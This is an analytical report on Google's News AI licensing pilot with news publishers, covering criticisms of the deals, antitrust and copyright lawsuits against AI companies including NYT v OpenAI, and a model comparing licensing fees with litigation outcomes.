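### Helping to build a substitute

Buttle also argues that Google uses journalism to make products that replace visits to news sites. He says only 5 per cent of searches in AI Mode lead to a click on an outside website, so Google captures nearly all the economic value of the journalism it uses there. If better material improves those products, publishers that supply it strengthen a competitor. Ponsford's adviser said Google might win the consumer AI market within two years and then no longer have to pay publishers.

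A similar criticism applies to CNN's agreement with Meta. The Irish Times (2026) argued in an opinion column that Meta's licensing deals keep people inside its apps, where news becomes "fuel for the AI layer".

A publisher that signs contributes more to the substitute when Google could not otherwise get its material. The criticism is therefore strongest for publishers with the most exclusive material, such as paywalled reporting or archives, provided that their contracts cover AI Mode, Gemini or training. The British offers reportedly do, but the signed terms are secret.

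The signers' most practical reply is that Google was using their work anyway. One British publisher told Ponsford it was weighing the visits lost to AI Overviews against the new income. Another said Google was at least talking to publishers and trying to establish a legal basis for scraping, while other AI companies took what they wanted. In January 2026 the News/Media Alliance, which represents American publishers, complained that Google tied a site's appearance in Search to its appearance in AI answers. A publisher in that position would have done little to protect its work by refusing a fee.

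This reply weakened in June, when Google began letting British sites opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search. A publisher that signed after that date may have given up a real choice, if Google does exclude those that opt out. The reply still holds for past training, which no publisher can reverse.

Signers can also point to Google's promise of attribution and links. Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail said at the London summit, speaking about AI companies in general, that attribution alone amounts to making a company say "where I stole your content from". He added that a spoken credit is worth much less than a clickable link, which matters for the pilot's audio briefings. His comparison with theft does not fit companies that pay for a licence, but his point about audio also applies to licensed material.

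The remaining reply is that partners can influence the features. Google says it works with publishers to explore how AI can help people "easily decide where to click out", and a partner could presumably ask for a shorter preview or a more visible link. No partner has publicly named a change it obtained, so it is unclear whether partners have this influence.

### Selected partners and small outlets

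Buttle predicted that the pilot would leave smaller publishers "in the cold", a concern that predates the pilot. Enders Analysis' *AI product evolution* lists a 2024 research note, "Deals for the chosen few", in which the firm warned that not all publishers would see a substantial return from AI licensing. The argument is that Google gives its chosen partners money and prominent placement that others lack, so the pilot widens the gap between those outlets and their local competitors.

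Google included some small newsrooms, but choosing one small outlet can still harm another. If one of two newspapers in a county receives a fee and appears on article cards in the Google News app, it can hire another reporter and reach new readers while its competitor can't.

Ponsford asked Google how publishers qualify, and the reply he quotes contains no criteria. Kint told him that Google was offering the AI deals to all its News Showcase partners in Britain. If Showcase was the main way into the pilot, outlets that Google had left out of it may have missed out again.

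Canada chose a more open method. A collective organisation distributes Google's money among eligible news businesses, mainly according to how many journalists they employ, so a small newsroom doesn't have to persuade Google that its articles are worth buying. But a newsroom producing exceptional work receives no more per journalist than one rewriting press releases. Trade bodies could also negotiate for small members, as the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, suggests in DW Akademie's *Generative AI is an Existential Threat to Journalism*.

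Large signers have no obvious duty to refuse Google's money just because it offers others less. But they could support access on published terms without giving up their own fees, and the Guardian and the Financial Times could do so through SPUR.

### Google's money and coverage of Google

No named critic appears to have accused a News AI partner of softening its coverage of Google. The worry that one might is based on the general premise that newsrooms become reluctant to offend a company that helps fund them. Kint called the deals an attempt to "buy some friends" while regulators investigate Google, a claim about publishers' political support more than their reporting.

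Research on advertising income gives reason for concern. Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen found that American newspapers gave less coverage to car safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly. Evidence that Google's earlier funding influenced coverage is weaker. Fanta and Dachwitz examined its grants to European media in *Google, the media patron* (2020) and found no sign that Google had tried to dictate coverage, though some interviewees worried about self-censorship.

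The fee's influence on coverage probably depends on its share of a publisher's income. A £3 million fee would be 1 per cent of income for a publisher with revenue of £300 million, and few editors would drop a good investigation to protect it. A local site that received £50,000 and had revenue of £500,000 would depend on Google for a tenth of its income. Even publishers outside the pilot rely on Google for readers and often for advertising, so refusing the fee would not remove the conflict of interest.

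Researchers could compare how partners and other outlets covered the same event, such as the European Commission's investigation, before and after the partners signed. To do that, they would need to know which publications are in the pilot and when each joined, but Google has named only a small minority of them. So readers, too, often can't tell whether an article about Google comes from an outlet it pays.

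Partners could help with that by disclosing their deals whenever they cover Google, as Sicurella disclosed her newspaper's link to Axios. They may not be free to say how much Google pays them, and outsiders don't know whether the contracts also restrict public criticism of Google.

### Journalists' share of the money

Publishers sign the contracts and receive the fees for articles that journalists wrote. Writing about AI licensing in general, Leidig and Hyde ask in *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* why many reporters are still short of money despite agreements such as OpenAI's with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. None of the named News AI partners appears to have said whether it will share its fee with staff or freelancers.

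The strongest union criticism of a Google deal concerns the California package. In NewsGuild's *America’s journalists oppose California’s backroom deal between AI companies and news bosses*, union leaders told the state legislature that they "condemn the news executives who consented to it in our names" and complained that no organisation representing journalists had agreed to it. Such organisations probably didn't agree to most News AI contracts either, but the union was objecting to public policy made in private, whereas newspapers don't normally ask their staff to approve a commercial sale.

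United States law also favors employers, who usually own the copyright in a staff journalist's work. Staff have no automatic claim to licensing income and would need to win one in a union contract. Freelancers who kept their rights are in a stronger position because a publisher needs their permission to license their work.

Under the EU copyright directive, journalists should receive an "appropriate share" of what online services pay publishers for the press publishers' right. In France, Le Monde agreed to give its journalists a quarter of such income and has applied this to its OpenAI deal. Journalists at El País and Der Spiegel, both partners in the pilot, may therefore have a better claim to a share of Google's payments than those at CNN. But the directive covers payments for that right, and Google describes the pilot as a "commercial partnership". A publisher could argue that its fee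 pays for data feeds and joint experiments, which would leave less to share.

Publishers can reply that journalists benefit when a fee keeps a newsroom open. Kint opposes the deals, but he told Ponsford that a publisher that lost its Showcase money by refusing the new terms would "probably" be laying off journalists. PYMNTS had relayed a report of such a threat in June. A saved job may be worth far more to a reporter than a share of the fee. For example, £2 million would pay for 40 jobs costing £50,000 each, or give 1,000 journalists £2,000 apiece.

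That reply holds only if the money reaches the newsroom. A company could instead spend it on debt, dividends or its own AI products, and staff would struggle to find out. A union that wants to bargain for a percentage needs to know the total, which the non-disclosure clause may allow the publisher to withhold.

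## Signing deals and suing AI companies

News publishers have also sued over how AI companies use their articles. In copyright suits, they allege that an AI company copied their work without permission. In antitrust suits, they allege that Google uses its power in search to obtain articles for AI without paying. By December 2026 Google had defeated the main antitrust suits. The most closely watched copyright case, The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft, did not appear to have produced a ruling on whether the copying was lawful.

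### Antitrust suits against Google

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and The Hollywood Reporter, sued Google in September 2025. According to Tobitt, it was the first news publisher to sue Google over AI Overviews. Penske said Overviews appeared on about 20 per cent of results pages that linked to its sites. Its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third since the end of 2024, and the company blamed the loss of visits from Google.

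Penske accused Google of "coercive reciprocal dealing", in which a powerful company supplies something only if the other side supplies something in return. In its brief, Penske Media (2026) called the old arrangement, in which publishers supplied pages and Google sent them visitors, a "fundamental fair exchange". Penske argued that Google had used its search monopoly to change that arrangement, so that publishers also had to let Google use the same pages for AI answers that keep visitors away.

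Google replied that it had never made an agreement with Penske that could count as reciprocal dealing (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*). Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, dismissed the suit on 30 September 2026, along with a similar one by the online education company Chegg. Mehta wrote that publishers had only an "expectation" of search traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

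The quoted passage supports only the conclusion that Penske had not described the kind of agreement its claim required. It does not support Bryant's broader claim that, according to the judge, antitrust law does not apply to AI Overviews. Mehta is unlikely to have doubted Google's power, because he ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He dismissed the case before either side had presented evidence, so no court has tested Penske's figures on lost traffic and income.

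Mehta had already dismissed another suit on 20 March 2026. Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, which own small newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi, had accused Google of monopolising search and online news. *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (Law360, 2026) reports that Mehta found the publishers lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and had not plausibly alleged that Google has monopoly power in online news. The publishers also accused Google of tying, which means making customers who want one product take another. That claim failed partly because they had not shown that Search and AI Overviews or Gemini are separate products, according to *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (Mealey's, 2026).

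Penske lost because it had no agreement with Google, but every partner in the News AI pilot has one. If a partner's contract requires it to stay in AI Overviews, as the press reported in June, the partner could point to an actual exchange. It would still have to show that Google had coerced it and harmed competition, and it may have given up the right to sue when it signed.

Penske and other media companies are also suing Google over its advertising technology in a separate dispute, PYMNTS reports. Publishers' new AI lawsuits in autumn 2026 were against companies other than Google. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September, according to *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). By early November, American newspapers had sued Brave, which makes a web browser and search engine, and Canadian publishers had sued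 Anthropic.

### How fair use works

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which the government filed in the New York Times case, sets out the four factors that judges weigh when they decide whether copying without permission is fair:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A "transformative" use, which has a new purpose and does not merely replace the original, is more likely to be fair.
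2. **The nature of the work.** The law protects factual writing less strongly than fiction, which is a disadvantage for newspapers.
3. **The amount used.** Training copies whole articles, but AI companies argue that what matters is how much of the text reaches the public.
4. **The effect on the market.** Copying is less likely to be fair if it produces a substitute for the original or reduces its value.

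The first and fourth factors usually matter most. The fourth is particularly difficult for news publishers because copyright protects the wording of an article, not the facts in it. If a chatbot tells someone in its own words who won an election, the newspaper that reported the result may lose a reader without having a copyright claim.

Judges also consider each use separately. Training on an article may be fair even if reproducing it in an answer is not. In any claim against Google, a ruling that training is fair would not make AI Overviews lawful, because they rely on grounding.

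### The rulings so far

*Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025) collects the main copyright rulings up to December 2025. The table lists those that matter most for publishers.

| Case | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence, US | February 2025 | Not fair use: Ross used 2,243 legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross appealed |
| Authors v Anthropic, US | June 2025 | Training on books was fair, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The parties settled |
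| Authors v Meta, US | June 2025 | Training was fair on the evidence the authors had presented |
| 14 publishers v Cohere, US | November 2025 | The case can proceed because some AI answers were nearly identical to articles |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Germany | November 2025 | OpenAI infringed copyright by training on song lyrics |
| Getty Images v Stability AI, UK | November 2025 | A model that stores no copies of the pictures is not itself an "infringing copy". Getty won permission to appeal |

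The American rulings are less contradictory than they look. Ross built a direct competitor to the service it copied, whereas Anthropic and Meta built general-purpose models. Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, also said that the authors lost because they had hardly argued that Meta harmed their market. He expected authors with better evidence to win often, because AI can produce an endless supply of competing books. Lawyers call this theory "market dilution", and news publishers have since adopted it.

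Fair use is an American doctrine, so these cases would not settle a claim by Der Spiegel in Germany or Reach in Britain. The German Journalists' Association said the GEMA ruling strengthened journalists' position against AI developers. Getty withdrew its main claim in Britain because it had no evidence that Stability AI trained its model there. A British newspaper could face the same problem if it sued over a model trained in the United States.

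#### What Anthropic paid for

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' case. The judge, William Alsup, had already ruled that the training was fair use, and only the library of pirated books remained for trial. Anthropic was therefore paying mainly because of how it had obtained its copies, although press reports often cite the sum as the price of training on copyrighted work.

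The settlement covered about 500,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. The law sets damages at a minimum of $750 a book and a maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement, so a jury could have awarded anything from $375 million to $75 billion. That gave Anthropic good reason to settle, even though the court had ruled in its favour on training.

News publishers can't easily repeat that result against Google. Most let Google's crawler visit their sites to appear in Search, and that is very different from downloading pirated books. Their claim would be stronger if Google had obtained paywalled articles from a third party that had no right to supply them.

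### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the court later combined its case with those of other publishers. PPC Land reports that five news groups now claim more than 10.8 million works, about 6 million of them from the Times. On 4 September 2026, the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

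#### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's strongest evidence is that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says the company's expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 word-for-word copies of passages from the publishers' works. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates. Even using more than 250 million prompts to extract text, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works.

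These figures concern copying in ChatGPT's answers, and they matter less if the harm comes from answers that give readers the facts in new words. OpenAI argues that copyright law does not count this as harm because nobody owns facts. It adds that the Times has more subscribers than ever, and that an economist it hired found ChatGPT had no effect on visits to the publishers' sites. But two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981, so even if ChatGPT replaced them completely, the Times would probably lose few readers of its current news.

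OpenAI separately defends its browsing feature, a form of grounding, by arguing that it takes only facts from the pages it fetches. OpenAI says more than 96 per cent of the alleged copies were short extracts that came with search results from Microsoft's Bing. This part of the case most closely resembles a dispute over AI Overviews.

#### The publishers' case

The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole archives to build products that replace news sites. They quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said the advantage of chatbots is that they are "designed to answer your question" and don't just supply links. They also cite Microsoft's internal records showing that people clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from its chatbot, Copilot, than from ordinary Bing searches, though the size of the drop is secret.

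To support their market dilution argument, the publishers calculated that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, or less than one cent per article. This shows how cheaply someone could flood the market, but it doesn't show that anyone reads those articles instead of the Times.

One of their claims resembles the one that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from a research organisation whose licence permitted only non-commercial work in language education, research and technology. If the judge treats obtaining the articles as a separate act from training on them, OpenAI could lose this claim even if he finds that the training was fair use.

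Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times also wants Stein to disregard the rulings for Anthropic and Meta. Those rulings came from trial courts in California. Stein, a New York judge, has to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court for his region.

#### The government's support for OpenAI

The Justice Department sided with OpenAI on training. It argued that the market dilution theory confuses competition with copying. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked but did not owe him money each time she published her own work.

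The department limited its support, writing that some uses may not be transformative if a model reconstructs and distributes an original work. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made a similar distinction in a brief supporting neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Wikimedia believes training was likely fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. If Stein agreed, publishers would lose most of their claim over past training but keep a claim over continuing use.

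#### Where the case stands

Stein had not ruled by 2 November 2026. Axios expected him to decide within months whether the case, or parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. The losing side can appeal, so a final decision could take several more years.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence. Because that request is unresolved, the publishers are for now seeking judgment on grounding and answers only against Microsoft. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, Stein dismissed some of the publishers' claims in August, and in October they withdrew a study after OpenAI revealed that their lawyers had funded it without saying so.

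### The suits against Perplexity

Two News Corp companies, Dow Jones (which publishes The Wall Street Journal) and the New York Post, sued Perplexity in October 2024. They objected mainly to Perplexity's use of their articles for grounding, and quoted its invitation to users to "skip the links". In August 2025 a judge in New York refused to dismiss the case or move it to California.

The New York Times sued Perplexity on 5 December 2025. It says Perplexity takes articles from behind the newspaper's paywall and delivers them to Perplexity's own customers, even after repeated requests to stop. The Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity the same day, and CNN sued in May 2026. No court appears to have decided yet whether Perplexity's answers infringe copyright.

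Publishers may learn more about Google from these cases than from the training cases. Perplexity's lawyers told the Tribune's owner that the company "does not train any models" on its articles, so arguing that training is fair use would not help Perplexity. The court will have to decide whether a company may fetch a news article and use it to write an answer. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode do the same thing, but publishers accuse Perplexity of getting around their paywalls and blocks, while most of them allow Google to access their sites.

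### Publishers that sign and sue

According to the full title of the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, publishers "sign or sue. Or, occasionally, both." Some of the best-known publishers have done both, though they usually sue different companies from the ones they sign with.

| Publisher | In the News AI pilot | Other AI deals include | Has sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Yes | Meta | Perplexity |
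| Forbes | Yes | Amazon | Cohere |
| The Guardian | Yes | OpenAI | Cohere |
| The New York Times | Not named | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave |
| News Corp | Not named | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
| Condé Nast | Not named | OpenAI, Amazon | Cohere |

Publishers can sign deals with some AI companies and sue others without contradicting themselves. Anna Bateson, chief executive of Guardian Media Group, said when the group sued Cohere that the Guardian had signed with numerous partners to secure fair payment and attribution. A publisher that sues one company for taking its work also shows the others that it will enforce its rights, which gives them a reason to pay.

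Before making its agreement with OpenAI, Folha de S. Paulo sued the company in August 2025 and demanded that it destroy models built with the newspaper's articles.

None of the pilot's 18 publicly named participants appears to have sued Google over AI, and Penske is not one of the 18. Most of the 400 publications are unnamed, so one of those may have sued. Tobitt's list of cases includes no copyright suit by a news publisher against Google, while OpenAI has faced about a dozen suits and Perplexity about six.

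The most likely explanation is that publishers depend on Google for visitors, but not on Perplexity or Cohere. Google can also cite a 2015 Second Circuit ruling that allowed it to scan whole books and show searchers short extracts. And until Google introduced its opt-out in June 2026, publishers may have seen their problem as one for competition regulators. A copyright claim against Google could still succeed.

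### How deals affect lawsuits, and lawsuits affect deals

#### Licences as evidence of a market

In their suit against OpenAI, the authors represented by the Authors Guild (2026) argue under the fourth fair use factor that unpaid training deprives them of licensing revenue. OpenAI (2026) replies that the law does not recognise this kind of loss and that the argument is circular, because a company owes no fee for fair use, so the owner has not lost one.

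Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the authors' version of the argument. The judge in the Ross case accepted it and counted harm to a possible market for AI training data. The Second Circuit takes a middle position, counting lost licence fees if a market already exists or is likely to develop, but not if the use is transformative. For the Times, the growing number of deals may therefore matter only if Stein finds that training is not transformative, or not transformative enough.

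Google's pilot is weaker evidence of a market for training licences than a licence that covers only training. Its known features use articles for summaries and audio, and one fee reportedly covers several rights. The Justice Department noted that publishers could still sell access to live and paywalled material even if training were fair use. A judge could treat the expansion to 400 publications as proof of a market for direct feeds but as little evidence of one for training.

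#### Silence as consent

OpenAI also argues that publishers gave it permission by failing to object. It announced in March 2023 that websites could block its browsing tool through robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the tool. OpenAI says it could reasonably infer consent for anything it copied in the meantime.

If Stein accepts this argument, publishers will have to use opt-outs promptly to preserve their claims. The argument would have been weak for AI Overviews before June 2026, because opting out of them could then hurt a site's position in Search. It is stronger for British sites that have not used the new control since then. A signed contract would avoid the problem because it can state exactly what the publisher allows.

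#### Releases of past claims

A source quoted by Ponsford called Google's agreements "no-sue deals", which suggests that they include something like a release, a promise not to sue over past conduct. No partner has confirmed this. Companies often ask for releases when they settle a dispute or start a commercial relationship.

A publisher that would never have sued loses nothing by releasing its claims, but for one with a large archive, the release could be the most valuable thing in the contract. If the Times wins and other courts apply the ruling to Google, a publisher that kept its claims could seek damages for past training as well as a higher fee at renewal, while one that released them could seek only the higher fee. A publisher can't wait indefinitely for the Times to win, because American law allows three years for a copyright claim, which many courts count from when the owner discovered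 the copying.

#### Court decisions and later prices

If the publishers won on both training and grounding, AI companies would need permission for both, which would raise the price they pay for news. If the court found both to be fair use, AI companies would still have reason to pay for paywalled articles, archives and direct feeds, which is close to what Google says it is willing to buy. A ruling that allowed training but restricted grounding would favour publishers that produce new reporting every day over those that rely mainly on old archives.

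The pilot's agreements reportedly last two years, so contracts that began in December 2025 would come up for renewal in December 2027, perhaps after Stein's ruling but before the end of an appeal. Publishers that signed in October 2026 would have almost another year to see how the law develops.

### Comparing a certain fee with an uncertain award

Whether a publisher earns more by signing or by suing depends on the fee, the likely award, the chance of winning, the legal costs and the delay. The calculation below compares the two for a large and a small publisher. The award of $3,000 per article is based on the approximate amount per book in the Anthropic settlement, and all the other figures are assumptions.

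Each publisher can either accept a fee for five years or sue the same company and receive nothing until the case ends five years later. A publisher that sues has a 25 per cent chance of winning. The calculation assumes that money can earn 10 per cent a year, so $1 received in five years is worth about 62 cents today.

| | Large publisher | Small publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee if it signs | $3 million | $50,000 |
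| Registered articles the company copied | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Award if it wins | $300 million | $6 million |
| Value today of a 25% chance of the award | $46.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Annual legal costs | $8 million | $1 million |
| Value today of five years' legal costs | $30.3 million | $3.8 million |
| **Result of suing** | **$16.2 million gain** | **$2.9 million loss** |
| **Result of signing** | **$11.4 million gain** | **$0.2 million gain** |

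#### The large publisher

On these figures, the large publisher does slightly better by suing, unless its chance of winning falls below about 22 per cent. Two more years in court would also turn the gain from suing into a small loss. The assumed costs are realistic for a major case, since the Times reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024.

The most important assumption is how the court counts works. The publishers in the Times case want damages for each article, but a court could treat a whole newspaper issue as one work. If each issue contained 100 articles, the large publisher's award would fall from $300 million to $3 million. The publisher should then sign a deal even if it were certain to win, because the lawsuit would cost far more than it could recover.

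The same question could change the Times's damages by billions of dollars. At the legal minimum of $750 each, its 6 million articles would bring about $4.5 billion. Counting daily issues instead would bring about $27 million, because the articles date from 1928 to 2024, a period with just over 35,000 issues. Both totals assume that the Times wins on every article and qualifies for this kind of damages.

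The amounts publishers demand from AI companies vary widely. Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, is asking Perplexity for ¥16,500, or about £83, for each of 119,467 articles. Nine regional American newspapers want more than $10 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for hundreds of thousands of works, or over $10,000 per work.

#### The small publisher

Suing alone would not be worthwhile for the small publisher even if it were certain to win, because the win would be worth $3.7 million today and it would spend $3.8 million on lawyers.

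If a law firm covered the costs in return for 40 per cent of any award, the publisher's chance of winning would be worth about $560,000, almost three times the fee. Small publishers can also share costs by suing together, as the authors did against Anthropic. But American law allows these fixed damages only for works that the owner registered in time, so a local website that never registered its articles would have to prove its actual losses, which might be tiny.

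If the New York Times wins its lawsuit, other publishers can demand higher fees without having paid for its lawyers. That gives a small publisher a good reason to sign a short contract, keep the right to sue over past use of its work if Google allows it, and wait for the result.
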